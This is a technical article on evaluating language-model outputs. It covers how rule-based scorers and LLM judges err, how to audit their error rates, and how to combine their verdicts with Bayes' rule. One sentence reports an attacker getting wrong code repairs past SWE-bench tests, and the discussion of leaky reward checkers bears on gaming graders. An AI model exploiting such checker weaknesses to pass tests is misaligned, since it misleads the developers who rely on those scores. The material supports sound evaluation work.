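# Combining Biased Rule-Based Scorers with Language-Model Judges by Modelling Their Errors

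## Rule-based scorers, LLM judges and the problem of bias

Language models produce far more text than people have time to grade, so most grading is automatic. A *scorer* maps a prompt and an output to a score or a verdict. *Rule-based scorers* are ordinary code, such as a keyword check, a readability formula, a function that compares an answer with the known correct one, or a unit test that runs a generated program. *LLM judges* are large language models prompted or trained to grade outputs. Developers use both kinds to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward signal when they train a model further.

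LLM judges are more flexible than rule-based scorers, since a rubric in plain English is enough to set one up, but they are expensive. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, estimated that it would cost $183.67 to have GPT-4o compare some 60,000 pairs of answers, and about five cents to have it write 52 scoring programs, which then cost almost nothing to run. LLM judges also have their own biases. According to Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, they favour long, richly formatted or emotionally charged text. In the same paper, GPT-5 in its thinking mode was still more accurate than small committees of programs, picking the right answer 86% of the time on average over five datasets of paired answers, against 78% for the committees.

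Losing eight points of accuracy may be acceptable for that saving, but the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their total. A rule repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur. This repetition is the problem with rule-based scorers, but it also makes it possible to correct them.

### Three scoring programs

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) prints in full three of the 30 rule-based scorers that GPT-4o wrote for the study. Each program takes a question and an answer and returns a score from 0 to 10, along with the name of the criterion it supposedly measures.

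The program for "Language Quality/Readability" computes the Flesch Reading Ease of the answer and divides it by ten. The Flesch formula is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

so the program measures short sentences and short words. The question plays no part in it. Nor does the score stay between 0 and 10, because the formula has no such limits: a three-word sentence of one-syllable words comes out at 119, or 11.9 out of 10.

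The program for "Logical Coherence" uses a small off-the-shelf language tool to find named entities (people, places, dates and so on) in the question and the answer. The score is ten times the share of the question's entities that reappear in the answer, so it does not measure logic. Oddly, the line that sets the score ends with `if q_ents else 10.0`, which gives every answer full marks, even an empty one, when the question names no entities.

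For "Completeness/Coverage of Answer", the program uses TF-IDF, a standard method that gives each word in a text a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in that text and rare in others. It then computes the cosine similarity between the question's weights and the answer's, which is 1 when the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Because the program judges rarity from only these two texts, rarity has very little effect. The score therefore roughly measures word overlap, and an answer that copies out the question scores 10.

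Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, so the right answer to "Was Marie Curie born in Paris?" is no. The table gives the scores for a right and a wrong answer. Syllables were counted by hand, and the entity tool is assumed to find both names.

| Program | "No, in Warsaw." (right) | "Yes, Marie Curie was born in Paris." (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch readability | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Entity overlap | 0.0 | 10.0 |
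| TF-IDF similarity | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Average | 3.5 | 8.9 |

The wrong answer has the higher average score and also wins the vote two to one. The readability program ranks the answers correctly, but only because "Warsaw" happens to be in a short sentence.

This question was chosen to make the programs fail. With a longer, more open question, an answer that shares no words with it is quite likely to be off topic, and an answer full of ninety-word sentences is probably not a good one. The programs' scores therefore reflect quality to some extent, but they also reflect a good deal else.

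### Quality, noise and bias

*True quality* is the value that the scorers are meant to measure. Nobody observes it directly, so in practice it is defined by a correct answer or by careful human judgement. For the question about Marie Curie, it is whether the answer is right or wrong. For FeedbackQA, a question-answering dataset on which Zhao and colleagues tested their programs, it is the average of two people's ratings of helpfulness from 1 to 5. Both people can be mistaken. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, describe the "gold standards" of machine learning as "often biased and almost always noisy", and errors in these labels limit how good a scorer can appear when it is checked against them.

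*Random noise* is error that averages out over many items. For example, an LLM judge may unpredictably give an answer a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. *Bias* is error that remains after averaging because it has a constant direction or depends on some feature of the output, as when a judge adds a point to every answer with bullet points. The three programs above always give the same text the same score, so they have no run-to-run noise, but they have a lot of bias.

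Two numbers describe the errors of a scorer that returns pass or fail. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the scorer passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. A scorer that passes 90 of 100 good answers and rejects 60 of 100 bad ones has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference and would also change with the proportion of good outputs. For example, a scorer that passes everything has a specificity of zero but is 90% accurate on a test set in which 90% of the outputs are good.

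A scorer *abstains* when it casts no vote on an item, either because its rule does not cover the item or because its signal is weak. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from medical text, where the task is to decide whether a sentence reports that a chemical causes a disease. The rule looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns true if the chemical comes first, false if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing. The entity program should also abstain on questions without entities, because a 10 there looks like a good score but only means that the rule had nothing to check. To handle weak signals, each program in *Codifying the Judge* scores two answers and abstains if the scores differ by less than a threshold.

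The last term, *conditional independence*, causes the most trouble later. It is the assumption that, among outputs of the same true quality, knowing one scorer's error doesn't help predict another's. Two scorers that both track quality will often agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that the assumption fails. Suppose two scorers each pass 20% of bad answers. Under conditional independence, they both pass 4% of bad answers (0.2 × 0.2). If both give high marks for repeating the question, as the entity and TF-IDF programs do, the figure could be close to 20%, and the second vote would add almost no information to the first.

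### Why averaging and majority vote fail

The usual way to combine several scorers is to average their scores or count their votes. If an answer's true quality is 6 and four scorers give it 5, 7, 8 and 4, their errors are −1, +1, +2 and −2, and the average is exactly 6. Real errors seldom cancel exactly, but averaging still reduces the error. With *n* scorers of equal and independent noise, the typical error of the average falls as 1/√*n*, so four scorers have half the error of one.

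Now suppose the answer is long and all four scorers add two points for length. The scores become 7, 9, 10 and 6, and the average is 8. Forty scorers with the same bias would also average about 8. The margin of error would be smaller, but the average would still be two points too high. Length is a *confounder* here, a property other than quality that affects several scorers at once.

Only long answers get the two extra points, so the bias can change the ranking. A short answer of true quality 7 averages 7, while a long answer of true quality 6 averages 8, so the worse answer ranks higher. Adding two points to every answer would do less damage because the ranking would stay the same.

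Majority vote also gives a poor scorer as much weight as a good one. Suppose one scorer is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. At least two of the three are right about 82% of the time, so the majority vote is thirteen percentage points less accurate than the good scorer alone. If the two weak scorers are instead near-copies of each other, they nearly always vote together and decide the result, and accuracy drops to about 60%.

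Real panels of LLM judges behave a lot like this. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classical argument for voting, the majority of a panel of independent voters, each better than chance, becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from a benchmark on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent voters. On a companion dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best single member scored 84.2%.

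A formula from survey statistics puts a size on the loss. If *k* judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, then the variance of their average is what one would expect from

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With Kohli's nine judges and ρ = 0.391 this comes to 2.18, and with that correlation no number of judges would ever be worth more than about 2.6. Better models do not escape the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies and are each over 90% accurate on the test in question, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts.

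Majority vote is still a reasonable choice when the scorers are about equally good, or when so few of them vote on each item that they rarely conflict, because a more complex method can then improve little on it. Across five applications, Ratner and colleagues gained between 0.1 and 7 percentage points by weighting rules by their estimated accuracy. Their software first estimates the largest possible gain from weighting, using only the votes, and it used majority vote in the application with the smallest gain.

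### What a known error is worth

The alternative is to estimate the errors. An *aggregation model* is a statistical model fitted to combine all of an item's scores into one estimate of its true quality, using what is known about how each scorer errs. Such a model can still use a highly biased scorer. If a scorer adds two points to long answers, the model can subtract them. If a scorer is right 60% of the time, the model can give it a small weight. A pass/fail scorer that is right only 20% of the time can be made right 80% of the time by reversing its verdicts. A scorer provides no information on its own only if it does no better or worse than chance.

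Even a scorer that is unrelated to quality can help. In the earlier example, the biased panel scored a short answer of quality 7 as 7 and a long answer of quality 6 as 8. A program that returns 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one can correct this, because subtracting twice its output from the panel's scores gives the correct values, 7 and 6. The program has a *negative weight* because it measures the bias in the other scores, which the model can then subtract.

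This is also the best reason for mixing the two kinds of scorer. Reweighting a panel helps little when its members all make the same mistakes. Kohli tried established weighting methods, some with access to the correct answers, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. A scorer that errs differently does help. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, although the small models were far less accurate. Under a plain majority vote, however, the larger panel gained only 1.5 points and still did worse than a panel of just three leading models.

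Those judges were all language models, so the result is only suggestive for rule-based scorers. A readability formula surely errs for different reasons than an LLM judge does, but a program that counts words may share a bias with any judge that scores long answers higher. Measurement is needed to tell whether a given rule repeats the judges' errors or adds new ones. The whole approach depends on having measured the errors and on their staying the same on new outputs.

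The idea is much older than language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked with patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unknown. Their model later became a standard tool for crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label a few items each. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, applied the same reasoning to hand-written labelling rules, a small number of programs that each label a large part of the data, and the Snorkel system turned this into usable software in 2017. The approach was applied to evaluation in 2025, when Huang and colleagues built PAJAMA, which has a language model write the rules, uses them to judge other models' answers and combines the verdicts with Snorkel. In 2026, *CARE* combined such programs with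 ten LLM judges in one model that has explicit terms for the biases scorers share.

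## Measuring how a rule-based scorer errs

Reading a scorer's code is a good way to find its faults, but it gives little idea of how often they will matter. For example, the entity program's free ten points do no harm if every question names a person or a place, but they seriously distort the scores if few do.

An audit measures the scorer's errors by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels on a sample of outputs. Auditors label the sample, count the errors separately for good and bad outputs, break the counts down by features such as length and topic, and rewrite some outputs without changing their quality.

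Measuring a single scorer's errors requires labels. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) showed in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a checker's verdicts serve as the training reward, what a developer can observe during training is not, in general, enough to identify the wrong answers that the checker accepts. Their correction relies on extra labels from audits.

### Labelling and counting

The sample should come from the outputs the scorer will grade in practice. It should preferably include only one output per question, because a checker that fails on one answer to a question tends to fail on the others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. By the formula for correlated judges in the previous section, eight such answers are equivalent to 8 / (1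 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. So 200 labels, eight on each of 25 questions, are equivalent to about 42 labels on separate questions.

Labelling mistakes make a scorer look less accurate than it is, and the effect is largest when good outputs are rare. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are good and labellers err at random 5% of the time, they will label 95 good outputs and 45 bad ones as good. A perfect scorer passes only 95 of these 140, so its measured sensitivity is 68%. Rechecking the items where scorer and label disagree removes much of this error, but it slightly favours the scorer because labels that wrongly agree with it are not rechecked.

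In refusal detection, the two error rates can be far apart. A refusal detector decides whether a model declined a request, and the simplest detectors search the response for stock phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", on 200 responses from 32 models that two people had also labelled. The published percentages imply these counts:

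| | Keyword check finds a refusal | Keyword check finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see a refusal | 53 | 41 | 94 |
| People see none | 4 | 102 | 106 |

The check flagged 53 of the 94 refusals, a sensitivity of 56%, and correctly left 102 of the 106 other outputs unflagged, a specificity of 96%. Its overall accuracy of 77.5% doesn't show how far apart these two rates are. Most of the 41 missed refusals were polite or indirect and used none of the listed phrases.

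Many papers report *precision* and *recall* instead. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of passed outputs that are good, here 53 of 57, or 93%. People easily mistake it for specificity, but precision depends on the proportion of outputs that are good. If a scorer passes 855 of 900 good outputs and 9 of 100 bad ones, its precision is 99% but its specificity is 91%.

Labelling equal numbers of passed and rejected outputs is often sensible, but the raw counts can then give a similarly misleading estimate of sensitivity. Suppose a scorer passes 200 of 1,000 outputs, and an auditor labels 100 passed outputs, of which 98 are good, and 100 rejected ones, of which 15 are good. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 98/113, or 87%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 196 good outputs among those passed and 120 among those rejected, so the sensitivity is about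 196/316, or 62%.

Published figures need the same care. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The share of correct answers that the checker rejected could be much higher or lower, depending on how many correct answers it accepted.

### How many labels are enough

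The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for a sensitivity or specificity. If a scorer passes a share *p* of *n* labelled good outputs, the 95% interval is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

For a scorer that passes 90% of the good outputs in the sample, it gives:

| Labelled good outputs | Passed | 95% interval for sensitivity |
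|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.0% to 91.7% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many labels. The first column counts only good outputs, so if one output in ten is good, an auditor would need to label about 2,000 outputs to find 200 good ones. The other 1,800 would be bad outputs, which would give a very precise estimate of the specificity.

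Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that a scorer rarely makes them. If a scorer wrongly accepts none of 50 bad outputs, its true rate of wrong acceptance could still be as high as 7.1%. This upper limit falls to 1.9% with 200 bad outputs and 0.4% with 1,000.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of three automatic refusal detectors with the majority view of three people on 50 responses, and they agreed on 45. The panel caught all 20 refusals but also labelled 5 of the 30 other responses as refusals, so all its errors were in the same direction. The intervals are wide, at 84% to 100% for sensitivity and 66% to 93% for specificity. Fifty labels were enough to show the direction of the panel's bias, but a model that corrects for it would need more.

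### Features and rewrites

The next step is to split both error rates by features that might affect the scorer, such as the output's length, format, topic or the model that wrote it. Reading the scorer's code first helps to pick features worth testing. Splitting uses up labels quickly, because each group needs a usable sample of its own. It also produces false alarms, since with twenty groups, one of the 95% intervals will miss the true value on average. A group that appears to have a high error rate should therefore be checked on a fresh sample before anyone acts on the result.

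An auditor can find a scorer's errors without further labels by rewriting outputs in ways that cannot affect their quality. Any change in the score is then an error. The right answer in the earlier example, "No, in Warsaw.", is equally correct when rewritten as "No, Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." However, the entity program's score rises from 0 to 5, because the new version contains one of the two names in the question, and the readability score falls from 9.1 to 7.9.

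Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied this idea to four checkers for mathematical answers. Each checker compares a model's answer with a known correct one, the *reference answer*. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in 43 ways, most of which preserve the mathematical meaning by construction, such as changing 1/2 to 0.5. A checker that rejects an equivalent rewrite is therefore certainly wrong. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. The two lowest rates, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from two configurations of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, which disagreed on about half of the pairs of reference answer and rewrite.

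Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration, where a full stop after a correct answer could be enough for a rejection. Other commonly suspected causes were not responsible. For example, the default configuration accepted all 2,062 of Xin's unreduced fractions, whereas *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3.

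The spread between checkers is somewhat smaller than it first appears. Xin tested each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the four test sets differ. Xin also made up 2,000 of the reference answers, because sets and intervals are rare in real datasets. Without these, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the top two checkers swap places.

It is also hard to tell from rewrites how often an error occurs in practice, because models do not end every answer with a stray newline. A labelled sample is better for measuring that frequency, though rewriting is better for finding the cause of an error.

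### The forms of error

For a scorer that returns a number, a simple equation covers the most common errors:

score = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × feature + noise.

A perfect scorer has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. The table shows how a scorer scores three answers when one of these values is different. Only answer B is long.

| | Answer A | Answer B (long) | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2 | 5 | 8 |
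| Constant offset of one point | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Scale compressed to a third | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Two extra points for length | 2 | 7 | 8 |

A *constant offset* (*a* above or below 0) does not change the ranking. It matters when there is a pass mark (B would now pass a mark of 6) or when different scorers grade different answers.

A *compressed scale* (*b* below 1) also preserves the order, but correcting it amplifies noise. Recovering the true values in the third row requires tripling each score's distance from 5, which also triples the noise. In a plain average, a compressed scorer has too little influence and a *stretched* one (*b* above 1) has too much. An auditor can estimate *a* and *b* by plotting scores against human ratings and fitting a line, but noise in the ratings flattens the line, so the scale will look more compressed than it is.

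A scorer may compress some parts of the scale more than others. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia et al., 2025) reviews evidence that metrics counting the words an output shares with a human-written reference are fairly good at spotting poor systems but weak at telling medium quality from high. A straight line fitted to the scores would miss this unevenness, but a table of the average score at each human rating would show it.

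*Unequal error rates* are the equivalent problem for pass/fail scorers. If a scorer passes answers by comparing a number with a cutoff, raising the cutoff makes it accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AceMath-7B-RM, a language model trained to score mathematical solutions numerically. With a cutoff of 1, the model rejected 8% of correct answers and accepted 46% of wrong ones. With a cutoff of 7, it rejected 38% of correct answers and accepted 18% of wrong ones.

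*Missing coverage* means that the scorer fails to reach a verdict on some items. One of Xin's checkers compares two answers as text, then as numbers, and finally with an algebra program. It crashed on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted the rest. If the surrounding software records a crash as a rejection, the checker's sensitivity on these rewrites appears to be 87.3% rather than 100%. On wrong answers, it makes the checker look more accurate than it is, because crashes count as correct rejections. The remedy is to record crashes as abstentions and to report *coverage*, the share of items that get a verdict, separately.

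*Dependence on a feature* (*c* other than 0) is the hardest to see in an average. The same checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. Xin tested it on answers that were off by one, and it accepted none of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and all of them from 10,000 up. It accepted 16% of them overall, but this only reflects the share of large numbers in the test set. The rate would be zero for questions about people's ages and close to 100% for questions about house prices.

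One scorer can have several of these problems at once. An average error rate is safe to use only if the feature that causes the error is about as common in the new outputs as in the audit.

### Error rates of real scorers

Checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on the answers of a strong open reasoning model. GPT-4o supplied the labels, with the question and the reference answer in front of it, and on 1,000 examples it agreed with two human labellers almost perfectly. On mathematics, the precision of all three checkers was at least 0.99. Their sensitivity was lower:

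| Checker | Average of four mathematics datasets | Hardest of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

For example, the scorer rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, and a written-out product when it was the binomial coefficient C(*n*, 4). Answers in science come in looser formats, which probably explains the results in the last column. Sensitivity was lower for the better models in the study, the two reasoning models, because they solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to compare.

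Tao and colleagues deliberately picked 250 problems with answers that are hard to check and collected 750 responses from three models. They tested three versions of rule-based checking. One recognised 10% of the correct answers, Math-Verify recognised 39%, and a version of Math-Verify inside another software package recognised 68%. None accepted more than 1.6% of the wrong answers.

In these studies, Math-Verify's sensitivity was 0.93 on ordinary mathematics, 0.47 on science, 0.39 on problems chosen to be difficult, and 0.54 or 0.80 on artificial rewrites. All of these figures may be accurate, because sensitivity depends on the outputs being scored as well as on the scorer. A figure from someone else's benchmark is therefore at best a rough first guess at the scorer's sensitivity on a new set of outputs.

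Unit tests tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that giving HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured success by up to 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these disputed programs were wrong, so the longer tests had faults too. Deliberate attempts to fool the tests can succeed much more often. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs in real software, an attacker found a wrong repair that passed for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

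Tests can also err by rejecting correct work. When language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its general type, such as matching rule or test.

LLM verifiers, which are LLM judges that have a reference answer to compare with, usually lean towards acceptance. The clearest comparison comes from Cai and colleagues, who tested both kinds on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The survey gives their results:

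| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% |
| LLM verifier | 16.2% | 33.6% |

The LLM verifier was worse on both counts, though the comparison could well come out differently on answers in unusual formats, where rules do badly. The important difference for combining the two is that a pass from the rule was near proof that the answer was correct, while a pass from the LLM verifier was only moderate evidence.

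Keyword checks vary in accuracy as much as answer checkers do. The one described above caught 56% of refusals, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90% of responses, against 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier. Part of the gap between 56% and 90% is probably due to the choice of responses, because the 90% figure covers only those on which the human labellers agreed with one another, and ambiguous refusals are the ones a phrase list fails on. The studies also used different models, and a phrase list that suits one model's refusals can miss another's.

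### Programs and LLM judges under the same biases

Most of these checkers compare an answer with a reference, but the programs in PAJAMA score open-ended answers without one, so the main worry is that they respond to style. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang and colleagues tested a committee of eight such programs for five biases, alongside nine open language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

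Each test starts with two answers of matched quality. For *position bias*, the experimenters swap the order of the answers. For the other four biases, they alter one answer by adding headings, bullet points and emojis (*rich content*), inserting fake or irrelevant citations (*reference*), rewriting it from a male-only perspective (*gender*), or padding it with filler (*verbosity*). The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the change alters the verdict. The *bias win rate* is the share in which the altered answer wins.

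The table gives the results, in percent, for the programs and four of the models. The third column is the average of the published rates for the four biases other than position.

| Judge | Flip rate, all five biases | Flip rate, position | Flip rate, other four | Bias win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAJAMA programs | 12.1 | 0.0 | 15.1 | 39.8 |
| PAJAMA programs after repair | 7.6 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 35.6 |
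| Gemma-3-12B | 13.7 | 44.1 | 6.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.6 | 40.0 | 9.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 37.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20.1 | 93.5 | 1.8 | 55.0 |

The original programs had a lower average flip rate than all nine models, but only because the average includes position bias. A program scores each answer on its own, so the order of the answers cannot change its verdict. With position bias excluded, six of the nine models had lower flip rates than the programs. Extra formatting affected the programs most, changing their verdict in 23% of pairs.

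The bias win rate is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues treat a lower rate as better, which is reasonable for padding, since filler arguably makes an answer worse. But adding bullet points doesn't change the content, so a judge unaffected by formatting should pick the altered answer about half the time. A rate far below 50% could mean that the judge is biased against formatting.

### Repairing the code

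Huang and colleagues then tried to remove these biases by having a coding agent, Claude Code, edit the programs. They described the four biases other than position and instructed the agent to stop the programs from rewarding them. Among other changes, the agent deleted bonus points for numbered lists, bullet points and headings ending in a colon. The average flip rate fell from 12.09% to 7.60%.

The bias win rate for rich content rose from 48.9% to 53.3%, although the flip rate for the same bias fell from 23.1% to 13.7%. Since both win rates are close to one half, the rise may not mean much. A more serious problem is that the instructions named the same biases that the test measured, and the paper does not report the programs' accuracy after the repair. Accuracy matters here because a program that gave every answer the same score would have a flip rate of zero. Some of the deleted bonuses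 may also have been useful, if well-organised answers in real data tend to be better.

Repair is clearly the better choice when the fault is a coding mistake unrelated to quality. Removing stray whitespace and final punctuation before comparing two answers takes a few lines of code. If this change fixed all such failures and caused no new ones, the default configuration of Math-Verify would accept about 98.6% of Xin's rewrites instead of 79.9%. The entity program's free ten points and the loose tolerance for large numbers are equally easy to fix. An aggregation model could learn to discount a checker for answers above 10,000, but it would need enough labelled examples of such answers and would still have to rely on other scorers to tell 10,001 from 10,000.

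Repair is also more worthwhile when errors are concentrated in a few places. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used a small audit before training to find programming tasks whose tests accept wrong code. According to the survey, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where this would happen, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem.

Modelling the error is better than editing the scorer when the error and the signal come from the same feature. A program that counts details may score long answers too high, but length can also be a sign of a thorough answer. Deleting the count would remove the information along with the bias, whereas a model can estimate how much of the score to subtract. A small edit also can't turn a readability formula into a test of whether an answer is true. Sometimes a team can't change the code at all, for example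 because its results must stay comparable with a published benchmark.

Repairing obvious mistakes first and then modelling the remaining errors works well. However, the scorer's old error rates no longer apply after a repair, which can easily replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, as the defective replacement tests showed. The repaired scorer therefore needs a new audit on outputs that were not used in the repair.

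## Combining scores when the error rates are known

Once an audit has estimated the error rates of several scorers, Bayes' rule can combine their verdicts into a probability that an output is good. The audit can estimate the rates from labelled outputs or, under stronger assumptions, from how often the scorers agree. The examples here treat the estimates as exact. The raw scores need preparation first, because a high score may be good on one scorer and bad on another, the scales may differ, and some votes may be based on almost no evidence.

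### Preparing the scores

A higher Flesch score means easier text, but some other readability formulas return a school grade, so a higher number means harder text. Reversing the sign of one of them makes both scores run in the same direction. Very short and very long answers can both be poor, so a word count has to be converted into something like the distance from a sensible length before it can count for or against an answer.

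For scales and weak signals, PAJAMA, the system in which a language model writes the scoring programs, has a simple rule. Huang and colleagues first rescale each program's scores to run from 0 to 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

They then subtract the second answer's scaled score from the first's to get a difference, *d*. Each program has its own threshold, τ, and votes for the first answer if *d* is above τ, for the second if *d* is below −τ, and otherwise abstains.

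Suppose the readability program's scores in some dataset run from −2 to 12. The two answers about Marie Curie scored 9.1 and 7.9, which become 0.79 and 0.71 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the difference *d* is about 0.086. The program votes for the first answer if τ is 0.05 and abstains if τ is 0.10.

Taking the difference between two answers' scores removes anything that adds equally to both. For example, the entity program gives every answer 10 when the question names no entities, so the difference is zero and the program abstains, as it should. A bonus for length cancels only if the two answers are equally long.

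To set the thresholds, Huang and colleagues tried 15 values from 0.00 to 0.14 for each program and kept the most accurate one on a labelled validation set, which had 500 pairs for most datasets. When they had no labels, they set τ to zero. Scaling then doesn't affect the votes, because it never changes which of two scores is higher.

Their measure of accuracy covers only the pairs on which the program votes, which favours high thresholds. Suppose a program is right on 70% of all pairs, but on 75% if it votes only on the clearest 40%. The rule selects the higher threshold, even though two-thirds of the discarded votes were right. The cap of 0.14 probably limits the harm. The committees still reached a verdict on 89% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and the experimenters assigned the rest at random. With these random verdicts included, accuracy was 70.4% on PandaLM, the dataset with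 the lowest coverage. If half of the random verdicts were right, the committee was right on about 72.8% of the pairs it judged.

Abstaining is a crude way to give weak signals less weight. All of a program's votes count equally, so without a threshold for abstaining, a difference of 0.01 would count as much as one of 0.5. Abstention seems to help in practice. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), letting text-labelling rules abstain when uncertain improved the quality of the combined labels by 4.5, 3.8 and 2.4 percentage points on three datasets.

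Min-max scaling puts scores in the same units, but it doesn't make them equally informative. Even random numbers would span the range from 0 to 1 after scaling. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 LLM judges and reward models (models trained to score outputs numerically). They point out that a score of 0.8 can mean different things from different scorers. Scaling also doesn't remove noise or any dependence on length.

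Scaling by the range is also sensitive to extreme scores. The readability program gives −30 to an answer that is a 366-word list with no full stop and an average of 1.6 syllables per word. Adding one such answer to the dataset widens the range from 14 points to 42 and shrinks *d* in the example from 0.086 to 0.029. With τ at 0.05, the program now abstains, although neither answer about Marie Curie has changed. Capping extreme scores prevents this. The lowest and highest values should also stay fixed once the thresholds are set, or new outputs will change what those thresholds mean.

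### The log-odds rule

In this example, a keyword check has a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.98, and an LLM judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Half of all outputs are good, and the two scorers' errors are conditionally independent.

When the check and the judge disagree, a vote is tied, but their error rates can be used to calculate how likely the output is to be good. Out of 1,000 good outputs, the check passes 550 and the judge fails 10% of those, which leaves 55. Out of 1,000 bad outputs, the check passes 20 and the judge fails 70% of those, which leaves 14. So 55 of the 69 outputs that the check passes and the judge fails are good, or 80%. In the reverse case, where the check fails the output and the judge passes it, the counts are 405 good and 294 bad, so 58% are good.

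The same calculation works for any number of scorers. The *odds* that an output is good are the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a verdict is its frequency among good outputs divided by its frequency among bad ones. Under conditional independence, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the verdicts = prior odds × likelihood ratio of verdict 1 × likelihood ratio of verdict 2 × …

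The *prior* is the probability that an output is good before any scorer has seen it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after the verdicts = prior log-odds + one weight per scorer,

where the weight is

- log( sensitivity / (1 − specificity) ) for a pass, and
- log( (1 − sensitivity) / specificity ) for a fail.

| Verdict | Frequency among good outputs | Frequency among bad outputs | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
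|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check passes | 0.55 | 0.02 | 27.5 | +3.31 |
| Keyword check fails | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.46 | −0.78 |
| LLM judge passes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | +1.10 |
| LLM judge fails | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | −1.95 |

With a prior of 0.5, the prior log-odds are zero. The weights for a pass from the check and a fail from the judge add up to 1.37, which corresponds to odds of 3.9 and a probability of 80%, as before. Adding the weights assumes that the scorers' errors are independent given the true label. If the scorers share a bias, the sum counts the same evidence twice and the result is overconfident.

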